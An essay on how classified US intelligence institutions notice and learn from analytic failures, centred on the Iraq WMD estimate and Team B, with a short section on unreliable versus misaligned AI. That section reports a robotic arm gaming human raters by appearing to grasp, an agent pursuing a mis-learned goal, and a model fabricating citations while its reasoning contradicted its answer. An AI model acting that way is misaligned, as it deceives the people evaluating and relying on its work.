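# How classified institutions learn from analytic failures, and whether that transfers to AI incidents

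## What is an analytic failure, and how does a secret institution learn from one?

An analytic failure is a wrong or badly founded intelligence judgment that analysts could have avoided, or stated with less confidence, by reasoning better from the information they had. The term is narrower than "intelligence failure" as people usually use it, because it excludes careful judgments from thin evidence that turn out wrong. It can also include guesses that turn out right. Intelligence agencies make these errors largely out of public view. For decades, American agencies and their overseers have tried to find and correct them through methods ranging from internal reviews to commissions of inquiry. How well these methods can work depends on how the agencies reach a judgment and who gets to read it.

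### From raw reports to an estimate

Intelligence agencies first collect information by intercepting signals, photographing sites and running human sources. Staff then process this material by decoding messages, translating broadcasts and putting human-source reports into a form analysts can use, according to the US government's guide *How the IC Works* (the IC, or Intelligence Community, is the US intelligence agencies taken together). The material is still raw. A field report describes the source and notes its reliability, but nobody has yet weighed the report against everything else the agencies know, as the former CIA analyst Julia Curlee (2026) explains in *What They Want to Hear*. Analysts do this and write a paper, which counts as finished intelligence once the agency has reviewed it and issued it to decision-makers.

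A National Intelligence Estimate is the agencies' most authoritative joint written judgment on a question. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts under the Director of National Intelligence, produces these estimates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*. They forecast foreign developments and may describe more than one possible outcome. Officials disagree about how much the agencies now collaborate on such work. Two US officials told Reuters in November 2026 that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*. A CIA spokesperson replied that the agency "participates fully".

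Classification restricts who may read any of this. Officials grade a document by the harm its disclosure could do, and a reader needs a clearance for that grade. Compartments restrict access further by limiting information about a particular source or program to people whose work requires it. As a result, even an analyst with a top-level clearance may never learn that a report on her own subject exists.

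These barriers cause errors inside the agencies as well as hiding them from outsiders. In *Collection and Analysis on Iraq*, a review done under contract for the Director of Central Intelligence, then the head of the whole intelligence community, Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) examined the prewar work on Iraq. They found that clandestine reporting too often described one source in several different ways, so analysts thought several people had confirmed what only one had said. The presidential commission on the Iraq failure, the WMD Commission (2005), reported in its chapter *Analysis* that when some officials tried to build a database showing which agency had which experts, agencies contributed entries on condition that other agencies could not see them.

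### Failures of collection, analysis and policy

When events surprise a government, the fault may lie with the people who gather information, those who interpret it or those who decide what to do.

The intelligence failure over India's nuclear test of May 1974 was largely a failure of collection. *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975* (Shryock, 1977) describes the case. Richard Shryock had run a small office that wrote post-mortems, which are structured reviews of how an error came about. About a year and a half before the test, a National Intelligence Estimate had concluded that India could explode a device at almost any time. Reporting on the subject then nearly stopped, and analysts had very little new to work with in the months before the explosion. They had also lost interest in the subject, so poor collection was not the only problem.

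Before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, by contrast, collectors had supplied plenty of signs that Egypt and Syria were preparing to attack, but analysts dismissed them. According to Shryock's office, the analysts reasoned that an Arab attack would end in disastrous defeat, that any rational leader could see this, and that the Arab leaders were rational and therefore would not attack. In July the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had flatly asserted in a joint study that the Egyptian army could not cross the Suez Canal in force. The State Department's intelligence bureau had concluded in a memorandum that spring that the Arabs might well attack in the fall, for political rather than military ends, but by October the analysts had put it out of mind.

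The aftermath of the 2003 invasion of Iraq is an example of a policy failure. The intelligence community had misjudged Iraq's weapons programs, but it accurately forecast how the country's ethnic and tribal factions would react. Kerr and colleagues found that these forecasts had little or no effect on policy deliberations. The reviewers were former senior intelligence officers, and a verdict that shares the blame with policymakers suits their old profession, but they criticized the weapons analysis just as bluntly.

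### Four steps of learning

To learn from an analytic failure, an institution has to notice the error, explain it, change its practice, and check that the change worked. It can do the first two repeatedly without doing the others. The WMD Commission listed inquiries going back to 1949 that had found many of the same faults it found, and said those faults had survived because of institutional resistance, a lack of political will, and the classified nature of the work.

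**Noticing.** Secrecy removes most outside critics. Anyone can check a newspaper's forecast, but only the analysts who wrote a classified forecast and the customers who received it can check that one, and both may prefer not to. When a coup in Portugal surprised the agencies in 1974, Shryock recalls, nobody called for a post-mortem until a congressional committee took up the matter the following summer. His office did review the coverage of the 1973 coup in Chile and judged that analysts had been somewhat remiss in giving no real warning, but no senior official followed up on the paper. Outsiders can also find it hard to test whether an error occurred at all. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that it was retracting or substantively revising 19 products that, in its director's view, fell short of its standards and lacked political independence. Curlee, a sharp critic of the administration,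 writes that the director offered no evidence. Readers without access to all 19 papers cannot judge who is right. A closed setting may, however, let an analyst admit a mistake to colleagues without reading about it in the press.

Insiders have an advantage in explaining a failure. For the 1973 war, Shryock's team read everything pertinent that the agencies had published between May and early October, went through thousands of raw reports and interviewed scores of officers and customers. No outsider could have done that. The team also generally left individuals' names out of its reports, which made it easier for people to talk. But nobody outside can recheck the evidence, and small errors occur. In reviewing the 1975 seizure of the American merchant ship *Mayaguez*, the investigators timed the first alerts by the machine stamps on the cables. The stamps were off by about half an hour because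 of a weekend power shutdown, which the investigators discovered more or less by luck while the report was still in draft.

Reviewers can be this candid only while their readers are friendly. In 1975 the House Select Committee on Intelligence (the Pike Committee) obtained post-mortems under threat of subpoena and used them in its case against the agencies. The program ended that autumn, after seven reports. Shryock, who was not neutral, mainly blames the committee, but he concedes that the program also had flaws, that its sponsors had left, and that many colleagues had come to see the reviews as self-flagellation. Something similar may be happening now. The CIA (2025) declassified an internal review of its work on the 2016 election assessment, and Curlee reports that a former director faced a criminal referral over that assessment. Officers who have watched this have reason to write the next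 review more guardedly.

**Changing practice.** Secrecy shields managers from the public pressure that might force a reform through, but it may also let a willing director act fast. Within a year of the October war, the agencies had created the Alert Memorandum, a short warning paper that they could agree on over a secure telephone. Merging their competing crisis bulletins into one took three years and an order from the president. The post-mortem traced the 1973 failure to a fixed belief about Arab intentions, but most of its recommendations dealt with communications, paper flow and alerts. Only one, for a systematic way to present the views of devil's advocates, addressed the belief itself.

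Outsiders cannot repeat a measurement when the results stay classified. Shryock's office surveyed the Alert Memoranda in 1975 and decided that the system was working well because more than 20 had gone out and top officials were reading them. This did not show whether the warnings were right. Privacy could help at the checking stage by allowing a frank record of who got what wrong, since analysts have less to fear from a score that stays inside the agency. But people who need those records can also lose access to them. Shryock wrote his account of the program from memory and press reports because he could no longer see his own post-mortems, and the CIA cleared the article for public release in 2005. Readers with security clearances have better access to such lessons. The agencies' in-house journal, *Studies in Intelligence* (2024), includes spreading lessons from past experience in its stated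 mission, and the CIA center that publishes it also runs a Lessons Learned Program.

### Why the facts arrive late, or never

All four steps depend on ground truth, the facts that later show whether a judgment was right. A weather forecaster gets them the next morning, but intelligence analysts may wait years and then get only a better estimate. The CIA long put Soviet military spending at 6 percent of national output, then in 1976 replaced that figure with another estimate, 11 to 13 percent. Some questions cannot be clearly answered while they still matter. Kerr and colleagues point out, for example, that a secretive government can hardly prove it has no banned weapons to observers who assume it is lying.

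A warning can also prevent the event that would have proved it right. Suppose analysts predict an attack, the defenders mobilize, and the attacker calls it off because surprise is gone. The prediction now looks false. The historian Avi Shlaim concluded that "successes may be indistinguishable from failures", in a passage that Richard Betts (1978) quotes in *Analysis, War, and Decision*. Grabo adds in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings tend to go unnoticed even within the government, since one can rarely prove that a forecast averted anything.

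An apparent false alarm can weaken later warnings. Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did in October. None came in May, but that alone did not show whether the alarm had been mistaken. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had taken the May danger seriously, and according to Betts he lost so much credibility that he could not sway his colleagues in the autumn, when he was right.

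Counting correct answers does not help either. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and every year told people who feared war that it was not coming. He was wrong only about the two world wars, which gave him a success rate of about 96 percent.

### Betts's case that failures are inevitable

Betts, a political scientist who had served briefly on the National Security Council staff, argued in the same 1978 article that no reorganization can prevent intelligence failures. Evidence is too ambiguous to allow certainty. Leaders often dismiss correct estimates, so he considered intelligence failure inseparable from policy failure. Reforms weaken over time, and the usual remedies either require more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones.

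Two cases he cites illustrate the last point. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. In October 1973, officials made the opposite mistake, discounting raw warning signs because analysts had judged war unlikely in their finished reports. A rule to trust finished analysis over raw reports would have helped with Cyprus but made the October failure worse. Other remedies also create new problems. Assuming the worst produces more alarms, and Elazar's experience shows the harm an alarm can do when no attack follows. Presenting rival views to a president strengthens bad arguments as well as good ones, and a president who isn't an expert has trouble choosing between experts who disagree.

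Later history supports Betts's view that reforms decay. According to Marchio (2018), in *Review of National Intelligence*, the systematic evaluation of intelligence products that Shryock's office took on in the 1970s lasted only 20 months. In a newer book, *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), Marchio argues that many of that decade's innovations disappeared and that the agencies had to rediscover them after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the Iraq war. The office's criteria closely resemble those in Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US rule on analytic standards, whose current version Marchio helped to write.

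*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes the paradox Betts left to the field, that major failures happen even though accurate signals are always somewhere in the system beforehand. The usual reply is that calling failures inevitable leaves open how often they occur. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agency has a 10 percent chance of a major analytic failure in any year, and a reform cuts this to 5 percent. Over 20 years, the expected number of failures halves from two to one, but the chance of at least one falls only from 88 percent to 64 percent. Another failure is still more likely than not, and if one happens, critics will say that the reform did nothing.

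Betts may hold a similar view. According to a review in the CIA's journal, he asks policymakers in his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, to set priorities, choose between benefits they cannot have together, and accept an occasional disaster. The remaining dispute is whether a given remedy prevents more errors than it causes. The invented numbers also show why this is hard to settle, since the difference between one failure in 20 years and two could just be luck. Evidence that a reform works therefore has to come from large numbers of ordinary judgments.

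### Unreliable and misaligned AI

AI can also make bad judgments, and its errors come in two kinds that call for different reviews. Unreliable AI pursues the intended task but makes mistakes. For example, when summarizing fifty field reports, it might treat two men who share a surname as one person. Misaligned AI pursues something other than what its developers or operators intended. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a robotic arm that researchers trained to grasp objects by having people watch through a camera and rate its attempts. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping. A system trained on human ratings of its written analysis could similarly learn to make its work look rigorous.

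A reviewer can measure unreliability by sampling a system's output and counting the mistakes, and can expect a more capable system to make fewer. This approach works less well for misalignment. A more capable system may get better at pursuing the wrong goal, and its errors can build on one another because they all serve that goal. A sample with no mistakes may also be weak evidence that the system has the right goal. In another experiment that CNAS describes, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent performed perfectly until they moved the coin, when it ran to the right-hand end anyway. A reviewer had to change the conditions to find the problem, because no amount of testing on the original levels would have exposed it.

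A single error also does not show which kind it is. A made-up citation might be a slip, or it might come from a system that has learned to add citations because graders reward them. CNAS notes that when OpenAI tested its 2025 model GPT-5 on conversations resembling real use, the model sometimes fabricated facts and citations while its written reasoning contradicted what it told the user. The testers could see the contradiction because they had both the reasoning and the answer.

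## What went wrong in the Iraq weapons estimate, and how was it found out?

In October 2002, while Congress debated a war with Iraq, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate called *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Nearly all its conclusions about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons were wrong. US forces invaded five months later. A team called the Iraq Survey Group then searched the country for the weapons, inspecting sites, reading captured documents and questioning Iraqi scientists and officials.

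The table compares the agencies' conclusions in the National Intelligence Estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002) with the Survey Group's findings, as the WMD Commission's *Case Study* reports them.

| | Agencies' judgment, October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies: Iraq was rebuilding its program. It would probably have a weapon within the decade. | Iraq ended the program in 1991, and its ability to restart it decayed. |
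| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile plants for making the agents. Most of the program was larger than before the 1991 Gulf War. | Iraq destroyed its weapons soon after the Gulf War. There was no evidence of mobile plants. |
| Chemical | Iraq had restarted production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons of agent. | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. There was no credible sign of later production. |
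| Delivery | Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's 150 km limit, and drones probably meant for biological agents. | The missiles did exceed the limit. The drones were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare. |

The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence in the nuclear forecast. They admitted they lacked specific information on many key points. But the warning that they knew less about the nuclear program than they had before the Gulf War came on page 13, after they had twice written that Iraq was rebuilding it.

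The mistake was partly a reaction to an earlier one. In November 1990 the agencies had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered a far larger program than any intelligence service had suspected, and analysts were determined not to be fooled again. From then on they tended to treat missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things.

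### The aluminum tubes

As late as December 2000, the agencies saw no major steps by Iraq toward a new nuclear program. In March 2001, they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminum alloy. The CIA concluded that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the form a bomb needs. The Department of Energy, the government's main center of nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely casings for an 81-millimeter artillery rocket.

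The Commission was harsh about this error because analysts could have settled much of the question by comparing dimensions. The tubes had the same alloy and dimensions, including wall thickness, as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996. Yet the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specializes in conventional weapons, called rocket use "highly unlikely". Its two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, although the Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001. The CIA drew confidence from the center's opinion. When one of the CIA's own officers suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused on the grounds that the tubes were for centrifuges.

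Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested the tubes for the CIA and found that they would work in a centrifuge, but poorly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to produce one bomb's worth of uranium a year. It was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, more than any country seeking a bomb had ever run. State Department analysts thought the size of the order was a reason to doubt that the tubes were for centrifuges. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA told senior officials that this was probably a cover story. Once CIA analysts interpreted denials this way, hardly any evidence could count against their theory.

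The phrase "most agencies" also hid a disagreement about the evidence. Without the tubes, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion, based on other purchases and on reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. One of its analysts told the Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise.

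The African reports came from forged documents. State Department analysts doubted them in October 2002, but CIA analysts did not obtain copies for months. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, recognized the forgery as soon as it received the papers. One document mentioned a meeting on Wednesday, July 7, 2000, but that day was a Friday.

### Curveball

The judgment about biological weapons depended mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball", who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA's human-source branch passed on almost 100 of his reports without trying to vet him, because it regarded itself as a conduit and thought vetting was the analysts' job. The foreign service would not let Americans question him.

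In the estimate, the agencies attributed their claims about the mobile plants to multiple sources. Besides Curveball, three sources had each provided one report. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but never recalled his report, and by July analysts were using it again.

There were early warnings about Curveball too. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none. In 2001, satellite pictures showed a wall across the path he said the trucks took. Analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure the Iraqis had put up to deceive anyone watching by satellite. In April 2002, a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he reported.

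Around the end of September 2002, a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the service that was handling Curveball. By the chief's account, the representative called Curveball crazy and worried that he was making things up. The chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other sources. On December 19, one of his subordinates argued at a heated meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. A CIA weapons analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and backed by another source. The deputy director's assistant, who had called the meeting, deferred to the analyst and wrote a summary that played down the doubts.

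Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile plants to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. He had spent days trying to remove weak material from the speech, but nobody told him about the doubts about Curveball. The division chief says he warned both the CIA's deputy director and its director, George Tenet, but neither recalls it. The WMD Commission did not take testimony under oath and left part of this dispute open, but it noticed that criticism of Curveball became milder when officials put it in writing or passed it upward. People in the CIA's weapons analysis center knew about the doubts and how much depended on him. Some other officials knew about the doubts but not how much depended on him, while others knew how much depended on him but say they never heard the doubts.

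After the invasion, analysts from that center went to Iraq and checked Curveball's story. He had lost his job in 1995, the year his office had supposedly started the secret program. He had been abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers. One analyst who reported this says his office director accused him of "making waves" and that he later had to leave the center. The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004 and recalled his reports in May. Its inspector general attributed the delay largely to caution, because managers wanted to question Curveball and let the Survey Group finish first. That does not explain why the center had still not published a corrected assessment by March 2005.

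### Counting trucks from space

At the start of 2002 the agencies thought that Iraq held 10 to 100 metric tons of chemical agent and had not resumed large-scale production. They changed their minds mainly because of satellite photographs. From March 2002 analysts saw tanker trucks moving around ammunition depots. Trucks of this type had accompanied Iraqi chemical weapons in the 1980s, so the analysts inferred that these were carrying chemical weapons. The number of shipments suggested that the army already had these weapons, so they reasoned that Iraq must have made more within the past year.

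But the United States had also changed where it pointed its satellites. Imagery collection against suspected Iraqi weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, with a large expansion that same March, and many analysts did not know how much it had changed. If a truck visits a depot one day in ten, a satellite that photographs the depot on 10 days will catch about one visit, and on 100 days about ten. An analyst who counts the trucks but not the photographs will see a tenfold increase even if the Iraqis have done nothing new. Analysts could have guarded against this by comparing only sites that the satellites had photographed regularly before, but one of the most important sites, the Al Musayyib barracks, had no such record.

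The Commission thinks the extra photographs may explain at least part of the apparent increase. The trucks probably had nothing to do with chemical weapons anyway. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined Al Musayyib using inspections and interviews, and concluded that they had been watching ordinary maintenance and supply work. Analysts had other evidence of chemical production, but much of it was poor. One defector's story included the claim that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognized this claim as absurd but kept the parts of his story they found plausible.

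### How the uncertainty dropped out

The Commission calls the underlying fault "layering", which means building a new judgment on an earlier one without carrying forward the earlier one's uncertainty. For example, in 1999 the agencies estimated the stockpile at 10 to 100 tons, largely because of discrepancies in Iraq's declarations. In 2002 they made 100 tons the low end of their new range.

The truck argument had the same structure, with three inferences in a row. The analysts did not assign probabilities, but if, for illustration, each inference had been 80 percent likely given the one before, the whole chain would have been only about 51 percent likely. Errors also spread from one subject to another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq had little of a chemical weapons program, until Curveball's reports on biological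 weapons pushed them back toward their earlier view.

The public version of the estimate left out still more of the uncertainty. The National Intelligence Council had begun an unclassified paper for the White House in May 2002, before it had a classified estimate to summarize, and later tried to make the two match. The paper lost phrases such as "we assess" in the process. The classified text opens with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs, while the public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), begins "Iraq has continued". *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, an appendix to a report by the Parliament of Australia, marks the words omitted from the public version.

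### How the inquiries worked

The WMD Commission, also known as Silberman-Robb after its two chairmen, was the president's own inquiry. It had access to every document the agencies had used to reach their judgments, and its staff interviewed hundreds of current and former officials. It could also read a limited selection of articles on Iraq from the president's daily intelligence briefing. These articles were more alarmist than the estimate.

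The Survey Group was responsible for determining whether Iraq had weapons, so the WMD Commission accepted its findings and asked why the agencies had been wrong. The Commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence or to assign blame to individuals. According to its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the classified version ran to 692 pages. The public version reproduces as much of it as possible word for word but omits two whole chapters, one on Iran and North Korea and one on covert action. The members unanimously made 74 recommendations, most of which needed no new law, and some contributed to the analytic standards the agencies later adopted.

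Earlier inquiries had covered much of the same ground. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgments were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports, and it blamed groupthink. The agencies had only about three weeks to produce the estimate, and according to the committee's chapter *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, they had never before written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programs.

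The Kerr Group, the former officers the CIA director had hired, also emphasized the rush. The group wrote that three people had drafted separate sections from a mixture of older papers, which made it nearly impossible to apply consistent standards. The Commission concluded that the deadline had not substantially affected the judgments, because most of the errors predated the estimate. The history of the tubes and Curveball supports the Commission's view. The Kerr Group's more useful finding was about the questions collectors were asking. In 2002 the CIA's weapons center published a detailed list of what it still needed to know about Iraq's programs. The center wrote the list on the assumption that the programs existed, so nobody was looking for evidence that they had stopped.

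Britain's review, led by the former senior civil servant Lord Butler, reported in July 2004 that later checks had cast doubt on a high proportion of the British human sources. It criticized the government for publishing a dossier that left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was. Like the American inquiries, it found no deliberate distortion. But it concluded that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were credible, whereas the Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had done so after 1991.

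A 2006 CIA retrospective, *Misreading Intentions*, examined events from Iraq's point of view. After a senior official defected in 1995, Iraq disclosed much more about its old weapons programs. CIA analysts took this as proof that Iraq had lied before, and missed the possibility that it had now admitted most of what there was.

These inquiries agree that analysts relied on old assumptions and overstated weak evidence. However, their findings are not fully independent, because they studied overlapping evidence and the WMD Commission says it drew on both the Senate report and Butler's.

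### Did politics shape the estimate?

The Commission found no evidence that analysts had changed a judgment under political pressure, and every analyst it questioned denied doing so. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization, who handles analysts' complaints about slanted work, had reached a similar conclusion after confidential interviews in late 2003. He was looking mainly at the CIA's slow reassessment after the war, however.

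Other evidence supports this view. The CIA had adopted its theory about the tubes in 2001, and Curveball had changed the agencies' assessment of biological weapons in 2000, under a different president. The Kerr Group adds that officials repeatedly pressed analysts for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but the analysts maintained that the two had no operational relationship. If they had been willing to change their findings to please the White House, this would have been an obvious place to do it.

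Interviews are better at detecting an order to change a conclusion than a reluctance to question a convenient one. The Commission's own evidence contains signs of that reluctance. The national intelligence officer for the Middle East described a "zeitgeist" in which analysts increasingly thought war was inevitable. Working-level analysts said that managers rewarded agreement with the consensus and discouraged dissent. In a 2004 survey, 17 percent of the weapons center's analysts said that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's whole analysis directorate, so the pressure to conform may not have been specific to Iraq. Kerr and colleagues left open whether the political climate had contributed.

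The Commission could not examine how policymakers used the intelligence. *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes Iraq as the most notorious case of failure in relations between intelligence agencies and policymakers. Paul Pillar, then the intelligence officer for the Middle East, puts more of the blame on leaders. According to Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), he argues that the estimate undercut the case for war, because the agencies thought Saddam Hussein was unlikely to use such weapons against the United States, or give them to terrorists, unless it invaded Iraq. The declassified text partly supports him, though the agencies had low confidence in those judgments. In 2008 the Senate committee reported that intelligence had generally supported officials' statements about Iraqi weapons,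 though not always the certainty they expressed, and had not supported their claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

The Commission made a good case that nobody ordered analysts to change their conclusions. It did not rule out that politics influenced how hard they looked for mistakes, and it had no mandate to clear the policymakers.

### Would better tradecraft have changed the answer?

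Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, thought the official inquiries expected too much of better methods. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, reviewed in Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, he argued that careful analysts should have been less certain but would still have concluded that Iraq probably had weapons programs. The belief rested less on particular reports than on Iraq's history. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors and accepted years of costly sanctions. The true explanation, that he had destroyed the weapons but kept acting as if he had them, seemed less plausible at the time.

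The Commission and the Kerr Group concede much of this. The Commission thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons. It also doubted that a closer study of Iraqi politics would have changed the result, because the regional specialists shared the same assumptions. The Kerr Group thought that even a deliberate review of those assumptions would probably have left the judgments standing. Analysts at the State Department's intelligence bureau had the same evidence and were the most skeptical about the nuclear program, but even they thought that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort toward them.

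The agencies' specific claims about Iraq's programs depended much more on the bad evidence than did their general judgment that Iraq probably had programs of some kind. Without the tubes, the CIA and the DIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. An official at the December meeting recalled that, without Curveball, the biological case had one other human source "but not much more". Without the trucks, analysts would have had little reason to abandon their earlier view that Iraq could restart chemical production but had not done so on a large scale. Better work would probably have returned the agencies to roughly their position in 2000, when they thought that Iraq could have biological weapons and saw no firm evidence of a revived nuclear program.

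Jervis is therefore right that tradecraft would not have led the agencies to announce that Iraq had disarmed. But I think he gives too little weight to the difference between saying that Iraq could have weapons and saying that it has them, which matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to invade.

### What made the error visible

Before the war, outside evidence had little effect. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in the fall of 2002, and the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. The CIA and the Army center did not change their view. While Saddam's government controlled the country, analysts could attribute every empty building to concealment.

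The invasion removed that explanation and allowed the estimate to be tested in a way few analytic judgments ever are. The Survey Group investigated 11 sites linked to the suspicious truck movements, inspected the two that had looked most incriminating in depth, and found no chemical weapons. It interviewed 30 of about 60 leading Iraqi chemical weapons scientists, all of whom denied doing such work since 1990. CIA analysts could talk to Curveball's former supervisors and family, and later check his travel records.

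Political pressure then made it hard for the agencies to keep the findings internal. In July 2003 the White House released parts of the estimate. Representative King, a New York Republican, entered them in the Congressional Record to defend the president against what he called baseless charges (King 2003). By early 2004 the public also had reports from UN inspectors, testimony from the former Survey Group adviser David Kay, and a speech by Tenet defending the agencies' work. Paul Kerr's *Contrasting Views on Iraq's WMD* compares their accounts with the original claims.

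Access to Iraq let analysts discover that Curveball had lied, but his reports stayed in circulation for months afterward. The public controversy led to inquiries whose investigators could demand the files and ask why the errors had happened. By March 2005, the CIA's analysts agreed that the tubes had most likely been for rockets, but the agency had still not published a reassessment.

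## What did Team B show about letting outsiders check classified analysis?

The inquiries into the Iraq estimate began after the invasion had exposed its errors, but in 1976 the United States tried to check an estimate before issuing it. The CIA let three groups of outsiders read the secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces and write their own assessments, while the agencies' analysts prepared that year's National Intelligence Estimate on the subject. Giving separate teams the same evidence and comparing their conclusions is called competitive analysis. The outsiders became known as Team B and the government analysts as Team A. Most accounts cover only the group led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, which concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war.

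### A long quarrel over the estimates

The idea came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders who advised the president on the agencies' work. Its members thought, with some reason, that the estimates underrated Soviet progress. In 1964 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970. It had 1,371, according to the former CIA analyst and diplomat Raymond Garthoff in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The agencies had also made the opposite mistake in 1957, when they forecast that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 such missiles by mid-1961. It had four.

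Historians usually describe Team B as President Gerald Ford's concession to opponents of arms control. Giordana Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* uses archival records to place it in a much longer struggle over who controlled intelligence estimates. Until 1973, the Office of National Estimates ran the estimating process and pushed the agencies toward one agreed text. Its members were intelligence professionals, retired officers, diplomats and academics. In 1966 a State Department official suggested bringing in outsiders, but a White House aide dismissed the idea as "another Gaither panel", referring to a 1957 group that had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear strength.

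The pressure grew under President Nixon. His defense secretary wanted the analysts to confirm that a large Soviet missile, the SS-9, carried several independently aimed warheads, which would have helped justify an American missile defense system. They refused, but the CIA director had them add compromise wording to the 1969 estimate. A White House aide called the draft "a strenuous exercise in avoiding meaningful conclusions". In 1973 a new CIA director, William Colby, abolished the Office and gave its work to individual officers, whom he ordered to stay in close contact with White House staff.

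The Board asked Ford for a competing estimate in August 1975. Colby, with the unanimous support of the agency heads, proposed that the Board examine the next regular estimate first. It did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) gives this chronology. Pulcini adds that Ford gave in while hard-liners in his own party were challenging him for the presidential nomination. But she also shows that officials had been complaining for a decade about how the estimates handled uncertainty and Soviet intentions, some because they wanted better analysis and others because they wanted analysis that suited their policies.

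### Three teams

Two of the teams worked on technical questions and described their work at a joint meeting in September 1976, recorded in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), a file of minutes and memoranda. Roland Herbst spoke for the team on missile accuracy. His group believed Soviet guidance instruments were better than the estimates indicated, although it had no data on the guidance systems of two of the newest missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19.

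Charles Lerch and Jim Drake spoke about air defense, particularly whether American bombers could reach their targets by flying low. Lerch expected the B-52 and the planned B-1 to have great difficulty doing so. Drake thought Soviet defenses could probably reduce an attacking force to 10 or 15 percent of its original size. Both said they had more data than they had time to evaluate.

Pipes's team asked what Soviet leaders wanted their weapons for. Its other members were the professor William Van Cleave, Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation, and the retired generals John Vogt and Daniel Graham. As head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Graham had already pressed the administration to correct the estimates. The advisers included Paul Wolfowitz, then at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Paul Nitze, a veteran official and well-known critic of the arms talks with Moscow.

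*Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the report by Pipes's Team B group, openly states that the members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a more somber view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their task was to determine whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates suggested. At their first meeting, on August 18, a month before the expert briefings, they agreed to write a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as the belief that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. They had twelve weeks in all, which they admitted in the report was too short.

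The report argued that analysts relied too much on "hard" data from satellites and listening devices. Such data showed what weapons the Soviet Union had but not why it wanted them. Analysts inferred the motives, often without noticing, by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, a mistake the team called mirror-imaging. For example, Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted nuclear weapons only to deter an attack. Pipes's team gave more weight to "soft" evidence such as Russian history, Soviet military writings and what the Communist Party told its own members. It concluded that Soviet leaders sought superiority, and that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

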